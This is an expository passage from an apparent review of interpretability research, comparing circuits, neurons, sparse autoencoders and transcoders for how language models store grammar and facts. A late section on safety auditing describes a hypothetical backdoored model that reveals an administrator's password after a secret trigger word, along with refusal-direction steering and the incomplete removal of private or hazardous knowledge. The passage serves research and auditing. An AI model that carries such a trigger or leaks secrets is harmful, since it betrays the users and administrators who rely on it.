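$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing},$$

where $m$ is the full model's score, $m_\varnothing$ the score on the altered prompt, and $m_C$ the score when only the circuit's connections carry the original signals. If the full model scores 0.9, the altered prompt gives −0.9 and the circuit scores 0.63, then $F$ is $1.53/1.8 = 0.85$. The circuits were small. On average, the one for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's connections and the one for coloured objects 3.00%.

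Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of $20/180 = 0.11$. Cross-task faithfulness is the value of $F$ when the circuit for one task has to perform another. These are the medians:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
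|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlaps give little support to a division between formal and functional circuits. Most are well above chance, which is about 0.01 for two random circuits that each contain 2% of the connections. If models had something like the brain's language network, the formal circuits should share far more with one another than with the functional ones, but they share only slightly more.

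Cross-task faithfulness does separate the groups. A circuit performs other tasks of its own kind badly, and tasks of the other kind hardly at all. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks ended up together. The grouping was clearer still when they built circuits from whole components, or from individual entries of the components' outputs, instead of connections. (They call these entries neurons, but they are not the hidden neurons that Dai and colleagues searched.)

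Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most, whereas overlap counts all connections equally. Its weakness is that a circuit lacking one essential connection may fail a task even if it contains most of the others. Some formal tasks also have similar requirements, since subject-verb agreement and the invented words both depend on telling singular from plural.

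The choice of tasks is a larger problem for the dispute about facts. Four of the functional tasks depend little on stored facts because the prompt supplies the information needed, such as that the apple is in Box F. "Roses are a type of flower" could be a fact triple, but it counts as formal because it concerns the meaning of a word. Only the capitals tasks clearly test recall. Hanna and colleagues tested capitals in both directions, and when they clustered the tasks by connections, the two directions grouped together, apart from the formal tasks and the other functional ones. This suggests that recall is separate from grammar, but the evidence comes from a single relation.

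The models use many of the same connections to get from France to Paris as from Paris to France, with an overlap of 0.43. These connections join whole layers, so the overlap doesn't show that the same neurons hold both associations.

### The same layers, but perhaps different neurons

Most of the connections common to all the tasks run between feed-forward layers. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, a pattern Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". When they excluded the shared part from the comparison, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

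The backbone does not establish a single mechanism, because each feed-forward layer counts as one component here. A layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks could both depend on the same layer but use entirely different neurons in it.

For the same reason, these results don't contradict those of Niu and colleagues, whose comparisons don't show whether grammar and facts use the same neurons. Their similarity score, $R_1^2$, could have helped to show this if they had calculated it for grammar and fact prompts together, but they calculated it separately for each construction and each relation. Suppose ten prompts about determiners all rely on one neuron and ten about capitals all rely on another. Each set scores 1 by itself, as it would if both relied on the same neuron. With all 20 prompts in one matrix, $\sigma_1^2$ is 10 and the score drops to $(10-1)/(20-1) = 0.47$, whereas with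 a single shared neuron it would stay at 1.

Low overlap doesn't rule out a common mechanism either, because a memory can store many things in the same way but in different places. For example, facts with different relations share hardly any knowledge neurons, but few people would conclude that models recall capitals and birthplaces by different mechanisms.

### A language network in models

If grammar has its own part of the model, removing that part should damage grammar and spare other abilities. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, and looked for the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. Each unit is one entry of the residual stream after a block, and Llama 3 8B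 has 131,072 such units.

Setting to zero the 1% of units with the strongest preference for sentences left ten models unable to write. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral mostly repeated the word "fool", but it finished the sentence normally after losing the same number of randomly chosen units. Removing as few as 0.125% of the units noticeably lowered scores on BLiMP and two other sets of language tests.

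This shows that the units matter for language, but leaves open whether they also matter for other abilities. A person with aphasia can show what they know by sorting pictures, but a text-only model that can't process a question can't answer it, even if its weights contain the answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that this is why the brain's separation of language from other abilities "is not evident in LLMs".

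Better evidence would come from units whose removal impairs another ability but leaves language intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs. They found convincing units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for understanding beliefs in only four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the most responsive units did no more damage than removing random ones, and on one set of mathematics problems, removing the least responsive units did the most damage. Removing the units chosen for arithmetic also harmed performance on social questions more than removing those chosen for social reasoning. Neither study looked for units specialised for facts.

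Even the result for language may have a simpler explanation. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few units in each layer can have activations up to 20 times larger than the rest. A search for large differences in activation is likely to select these units, and setting them to zero would disrupt almost anything the model does. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also warns that a unit can be very active for a language without mattering much to the model's performance in that language.

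### Grammar beyond agreement

Niu and colleagues tested only agreement, which may not represent grammar as a whole. Kryvosheieva and colleagues covered all 67 constructions in BLiMP, and in one analysis they searched the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers separately. The units that responded to agreement were mainly in feed-forward outputs. For several other kinds of construction, the units were mainly in attention outputs. These included negative polarity, which governs words like "ever", and filler-gap dependencies, as in "Bert knew what many writers find", where "what" is the object of the later verb "find".

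The units also varied in depth by construction. Those for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were concentrated in the last layers, while those for filler-gap dependencies, quantifiers and negative polarity were in the first. Niu and colleagues' finding that grammar and facts occupy the same top layers of BERT may therefore depend on the constructions they tested. A study of filler-gap dependencies might have found grammar in different layers from facts, and more of it in attention.

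Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no sign of a general grammar module. For a given construction, the units identified from one half of the sentences overlapped by 63% to 95% with those identified from the other half. But no unit was in the top 1% for all 67 constructions, and the most widely shared one, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. This agrees with the low overlap among Hanna and colleagues' formal circuits and suggests that models handle grammar with many partly overlapping sets of components.

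The evidence that these units cause grammatical behaviour is weaker than it first seems. When the researchers set units to an average value instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.88 points for the chosen units and 5.82 for random ones. Setting random units to zero had lowered accuracy by only 1.68 points. But the researchers used a single average over all units and layers instead of each unit's own average. In five of the seven models that average is almost zero, so the test was nearly the same as setting units to zero. Most of the extra damage from random units probably comes from GPT-2 XL, where the average is often far from zero. Replacing each unit's activation with its own average would be a better test.

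*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looked for features that respond to ungrammatical sentences. Removing these features made ungrammatical sentences more probable, as expected, but usually affected well-formed sentences too. The study concludes that information about grammatical errors cannot be cleanly separated from the model's general representation of a sentence. If grammar is that hard to isolate, it is unlikely to be cleanly separate from facts.

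### How far a single mechanism goes

The evidence is mostly against a single mechanism for grammar and facts, if that means they use the same components. Their circuits share few connections, and each performs poorly on the other's task. But this is nearly as true of the circuits for two different grammar rules, so the results don't support two separate systems like those in the brain either.

A single mechanism could also mean that feed-forward layers contribute to grammar and facts in the same way, by detecting a pattern in the residual stream and promoting certain tokens. Nothing in these studies contradicts that, but the claim is modest because the equation for a feed-forward layer already implies most of it. A direct test would find the hidden neurons for a rule and for a fact in the same model, replace each set's activations with their averages, and measure how much each replacement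 harms performance on both. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes another way to look within a layer, by splitting its weight matrices into directions used for verbatim memorisation and directions used for more general behaviour.

Mahowald and colleagues' definition also complicates Niu and colleagues' conclusion about grammar. Formal competence includes a language's statistical regularities as well as its rules, and the brain's language network is sensitive to which words tend to occur together. A neuron that makes "scattered" more likely before plural nouns would therefore count as part of a model's formal competence in English, even though no rule requires the plural.

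Such a neuron still can't explain how a model completes "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" with "are". Six words separate the noun from the verb, so attention must first carry to "cabinet" the information that the subject is plural. A store of familiar words also can't explain how Hanna and colleagues' models scored between 86% and 93% on the task with invented words. A feed-forward layer could have learned to promote a plural ending after "two", but "trult" was not in the training text, so the model has to copy it from earlier in the prompt.

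Recalling a fact also depends on attention, which selects the answer that fits the question. Other parts of functional competence don't depend on stored facts. For example, a model tracking which box an apple is in can learn the answer only from the prompt.

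## What the dispute means for choosing what to interpret

Anyone looking for a model's knowledge has to decide which parts of the model to interpret. If each neuron held a fact, a catalogue of neurons would also list the model's knowledge. But if neurons hold patterns of token production, the catalogue would mostly describe habits of wording, and someone looking for private data or dangerous knowledge might need to study different units. Many interpretability researchers had already moved away from single neurons because so many are polysemantic, but since late 2025 several groups have argued that they did so too soon.

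### Splitting activity into features

Polysemantic neurons make sense if a model has to represent more things than it has neurons. Chen and colleagues note in *The Knowledge Microscope* that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has fewer than a quarter of a million feed-forward neurons but learned from about 2 trillion tokens. According to the superposition hypothesis, such a model represents each thing as its own direction in activation space, usually involving several neurons, and this works because only a few of these directions are active at once.

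Suppose a layer has two neurons. Text about chess activates the first, text about rain activates the second, and text about Latin activates both. The first neuron can't distinguish chess from Latin, but the three topics have different directions: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such directions. It takes a vector of activations $h$, computes a longer list of features $f$, and rebuilds the vector from them:

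$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The autoencoder is trained to copy activations accurately using few active features. Given the activations $(1, 1)$, it could activate its chess and rain features together, but it activates Latin alone because that uses fewer features. This will be wrong for a text about a chess game in the rain. The training objective builds in the assumption that few features are active, so the autoencoder will describe the model that way whether or not the assumption is true.

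A transcoder has the same form but learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. It is a wider feed-forward layer in which few neurons fire, so researchers can replace the original layer with it and trace a computation through it.

Chen and colleagues used facts to compare neurons with features from autoencoders that Google had trained on Gemma 2. They ablated the units most active for each fact and measured the proportional drop in the right answer's probability. They also had another language model predict each unit's activations from a description, and scored interpretability as the correlation between predicted and real activations.

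| Units | Probability lost, 2B model | Probability lost, 9B model | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream | 85% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of the feed-forward layer | 73% | 78% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Neurons | 45% | 43% | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The top row is weak evidence about feed-forward layers, because the residual stream also contains the outputs of attention and earlier layers. The second row is the fairer comparison, and features still do much better than neurons. But one feature can involve many neurons, so removing it is a larger change than removing one neuron. Ablating a feature also meant replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's copy, and errors in the copy may account for part of the loss.

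### Neurons on the same benchmark

Feed-forward neurons already do what an autoencoder does, since each has an activation and a vector it adds to the output. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested them with SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders. These are some of the results for a middle layer of the smaller Gemma 2. The top-ten column includes only the ten most active neurons for each token.

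| Test | Autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Classifying text from a few units | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Separating two linked concepts | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Changing one attribute of an entity | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | not tested |

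Neurons come close to autoencoders on the first two tests, but so does a model with random weights. The random model even beats the top ten neurons at classifying text. Random layers pass on some information about which words they received, which is probably enough to recognise a topic or a sentiment. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence of what training has put into the weights. Ariyama found the same problem with knowledge neurons. The third test, which involves pairs such as gender and profession, does separate trained models from untrained ones, and autoencoders do clearly better on it.

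For facts, the last row matters most. The test is whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. All the methods left the other attributes alone at least 94% of the time, but an edit that does nothing would also leave them alone. The methods changed the intended attribute in about 1% of cases or fewer, so none of these units gave the researchers a usable way to change a single fact.

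One of the researchers also examined 50 units from each method, reading the ten texts that most activated each unit without knowing which method it came from. The researcher found a concept in 8 neurons, 9 autoencoder features and 11 transcoder features, and could make no sense of 36 neurons, 35 autoencoder features and 23 transcoder features. The transcoder's advantage was mostly in features for particular words or punctuation marks. This is a small sample with a single reader, but it suggests that switching from neurons to autoencoder features doesn't make most units readable.

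### Grammar and geography in a few hundred neurons

A unit can be easy to describe without mattering to the model's answer. Arora and colleagues therefore compared neurons and autoencoder features by how many of each they needed to explain a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". For each kind of unit, they looked for the smallest set that preserved the model's preference for the correct verb when they set all the other units of that kind to their average values.

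About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, were enough to produce nearly all of the preference. Ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. The model has more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons, so these are a tiny fraction. Autoencoder features did no better.

One reason earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders is that many of them used the entries of a layer's output vector as "neurons". The nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to become meaningful during training, but nothing similar acts on the entries of the output. Circuits built from output entries needed about 100 times as many units. This may partly explain why Kryvosheieva and colleagues found only weak effects on grammar in most models when they ablated entries of the residual stream.

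The other change was in how to score a neuron. Integrated gradients can be noisy in deep networks, so Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a number fixed for the current input. It then calculates every neuron's contribution in a single backward pass.

A mechanism spread over about 200 neurons would explain why Niu and colleagues seldom changed a model's choice by suppressing a few of them. But Arora and colleagues used sentences that followed four simple templates, so these neurons may not be enough to produce agreement in ordinary text.

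Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, RelP found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including groups for Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state.

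"Texas" doesn't appear in the question, and a model that had only learned to write "Austin" after "capital" and "Dallas" wouldn't need neurons that stand for Texas. These neurons are therefore good evidence that the model combines two associations through a shared intermediate step. The neurons' descriptions are less tidy than their group names. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The same circuit thus seems to contain both a representation of a state and something close to a token expression pattern. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked a suitable constant for each group, so the full set of 257 may be much harder to interpret.

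### Where features and neurons coincide

Ye and colleagues compared the output vectors of a transcoder's features with those of the neurons. Two thirds of the features resembled no neuron, which raised the suspicion that they were artifacts of the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) investigated this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

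They first had to decide what counts as one unit in a gated layer. When a gated neuron is strongly active, its activation is roughly the product of $x \cdot g$ and $x \cdot u$, where $g$ is its gate vector and $u$ its linear input vector. That product can be rewritten as

$$(x \cdot g)(x \cdot u) = \tfrac14\left[(x \cdot (g+u))^2 - (x \cdot (g-u))^2\right].$$

Take $g = (1, 1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1, 0)$. The product $(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$ is a quarter of the difference between two squares, $((g+u) \cdot x)^2$ and $((g-u) \cdot x)^2$. For $x = (2, 1, 0)$, the squares are 16 and 4, so the product is 3. For $x = (4, -1, 0)$, they are 4 and 16, so the product is −3. The neuron therefore detects two patterns, one along $g+u$ and one along $g-u$, and writes opposite vectors for them, which is why Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units. Some apparent polysemanticity may come from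 treating these two units as one.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose input and output vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, only 5.9% of features were neuron features, but they accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 37.1% of features and 82.8% of activations. On average, neuron features fire more than ten times as often as the others. This largely explains the contrast with the earlier study, which counted features rather than how often they fire. Depth also contributes, since the earlier count came from a middle layer.

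The remaining features are less reliable. Most of them did not reappear when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random initialization. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 appeared in both, close to 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer. Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the original layer on how the output responds to small changes in the input. On that measure, the neuron features alone and the whole transcoder both scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

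Transcoders did have one large advantage over neurons, which was that a single feature often stood for a specific phrase. The researchers took 1,500 common two-word phrases and found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. For 75.6% of phrases, the chosen feature fired on the phrase in the text that activated it most strongly. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. A classifier could still detect the phrases almost perfectly from the neurons, so the information was present, but single neurons rarely stood for a phrase. In a Gemma 4 model that divides its feed-forward layers into experts, and so has many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%.

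Many of the subjects in fact triples, such as "Space Needle", are phrases of this kind. Someone who looks only at single neurons could miss them, except in models like Qwen2.5 that have entity cells. But a transcoder may give a common phrase its own feature because doing so helps it copy the layer's output, even if the model has no separate unit for the phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such features.

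Neuron features are also rare in early layers and become common only about halfway through the network. The case for returning to neurons is therefore stronger in late layers, which do more to adjust the choice of words, than in the layers that seem to add information about a subject. Someone studying factual recall has less reason to rely on single neurons than someone studying grammatical agreement.

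### A model whose parts are known

None of these comparisons can be checked against the true features of Gemma or Llama, because nobody knows what those are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model whose true features are known. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at each position, which pushes every neuron to specialise. In a test of how well a description predicts when a neuron fires, its neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing.

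The researchers then trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They compared each neuron's output vector with the most similar vector each method had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, so learning the layer's whole computation recovered its parts better than copying its output did. But a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder's learned vectors were often well off even under close to ideal conditions.

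They also trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 specialised ones. Each of its neurons took over part of the work of about 150 originals. One helped predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" after "together" and expressions of time after "upon". This shows how fitting a computation into fewer neurons can produce polysemantic ones. The four original neurons that did these jobs separately each link a word to what tends to follow it, as Niu and colleagues would expect. But the model was trained only on children's stories, so it has few facts to store and can't show what neurons for facts would look like.

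### What a neuron's label supports

A neuron's label usually comes from the texts that activate it most strongly. If those texts are about Texas, the neuron is labeled "Texas". Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the sample includes only their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when it covers their whole range. In one layer of a Gemma model, neuron features typically fired only a third as often as the neurons they matched. Even a label that fits the strongest activations may therefore miss much of what a neuron does.

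A neuron's description also doesn't show what the neuron contributes to the model's output. OpenAI's researchers said that their method, which used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons, explained correlations, not mechanisms. Niu and colleagues cite a later check in which even the most confident of those descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Researchers have to change a neuron's activation to show that it helps produce an answer. Arora and colleagues changed the activation of a single neuron whose description mentioned state capitals, which made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of their 50 questions. This result supports a much stronger claim about the neuron's role in questions of that kind than the description alone would.

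A neuron or transcoder feature labeled "Texas" could respond to the word or to the state, and it might only identify Texas for later layers. A careful label would include the texts and range of activations it is based on, the sign of the activation in a gated model, and the effect of changing the activation. Researchers who claim that a neuron or feature responds to a thing, rather than just a word, should also test it on other names for that thing.

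### Whether knowledge is present or gone

Safety researchers often use localisation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it a standard first step for many interventions. To control refusals, for example, researchers search through layers and token positions for the direction that most affects whether a model refuses a request. To detect hidden misbehaviour, they compare activations with and without the phrase that triggers it. For these purposes, a location is useful if it helps researchers control or detect the behaviour, and it doesn't matter much whether anything is stored there.

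The dispute matters a great deal to anyone who wants to certify that a model does or doesn't know something. A search can appear to find a fact that isn't there, as happened with Ariyama's untrained model. It can also miss a fact because the model has a backup or uses other neurons for another wording. Barez and colleagues conclude that localisation is a useful starting point but "not a self-contained analysis", and recommend that auditors state how much of the model they examined. For example, an auditor who finds no circuit for deception in the highest-scoring tenth of connections should report that the search covered only those connections, rather than claim that the model has no such circuit.

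The review's example of how to use ROME is inconsistent with the review's own advice. In the example, a model reveals an administrator's password after a secret trigger word. The auditor uses causal tracing to find the feed-forward layer that most restores the password, identifies it as the place that stores the faulty association, and edits it so that the model ends its answer instead. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing does little to predict where an edit will work, and edits tend to suppress an old answer without erasing it. The edited model might stop revealing the password after the trigger word but still have it in its weights.

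Chen and colleagues taught 1,500 invented private facts, such as people's social security numbers, to Gemma 2 and then tried to remove them by setting selected feed-forward weights to zero. When they chose the weights by neuron, the model stopped giving the correct answer to only about a quarter of reworded questions, and it lost most of its ability to answer unrelated ones. When they chose by feature, it stopped giving the correct answer to about 70% of reworded questions, with much less damage elsewhere. The model still revealed the private answer in about three in ten cases, which is far too many if the purpose is to protect someone's data.

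Other methods remove a whole topic instead of separate facts. The review describes one called PISCES, which uses an autoencoder to find features of the topic, looks for neurons whose output vectors contain those features, and reverses that part of the vectors. Accuracy on the topic falls nearly to chance, while general abilities mostly survive. But the review warns that certain prompts may still recover some of the ability, with no sign that the removal has failed.

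Trying to bring the knowledge back is a better test of whether it was removed. The review reports that O'Brien and colleagues took material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted attempts to teach them the subject after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent than failing to find it in the weights, because the test doesn't require knowing where it would have been stored. But removing data before training is much more expensive than editing a model, and it isn't possible once the model has been trained.

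### Circuits that include attention

Niu and colleagues wanted researchers to look beyond feed-forward weights to attention and the way layers work together. Circuit research has partly done this. Yao and colleagues include attention heads in their knowledge circuits, but they treat each feed-forward layer as a single block. Arora and colleagues divide the layers into neurons, but their main circuits contain no attention heads. RelP also holds fixed how much each position attends to every other. Researchers can therefore use it to trace what attention carries to the end of the question about Dallas, but not to find out why the model attended to "Dallas". According to Chen and colleagues, attention selects the neurons for a particular wording. If so, holding attention fixed leaves out a step that matters for facts.

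The other obstacle is the size of the circuits. When Arora and colleagues traced connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. That is too many for anyone to read, and they say researchers need better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest starting with the 64 or so most active neurons in a layer, counting positive and negative activations separately, and checking that any transcoder features reappear when training starts from a different random state. This would make circuits smaller and more reliable, but it would leave out weaker activations, which may also carry information.

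Researchers can misinterpret even a small circuit. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of tiny networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the algorithm, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete. Those networks did a single task with an exact mathematical definition. A circuit for a fact in a large model would have to account for rewordings of the question, other names for the subject and reversed questions. The circuits for capitals have so far covered only one form of question.
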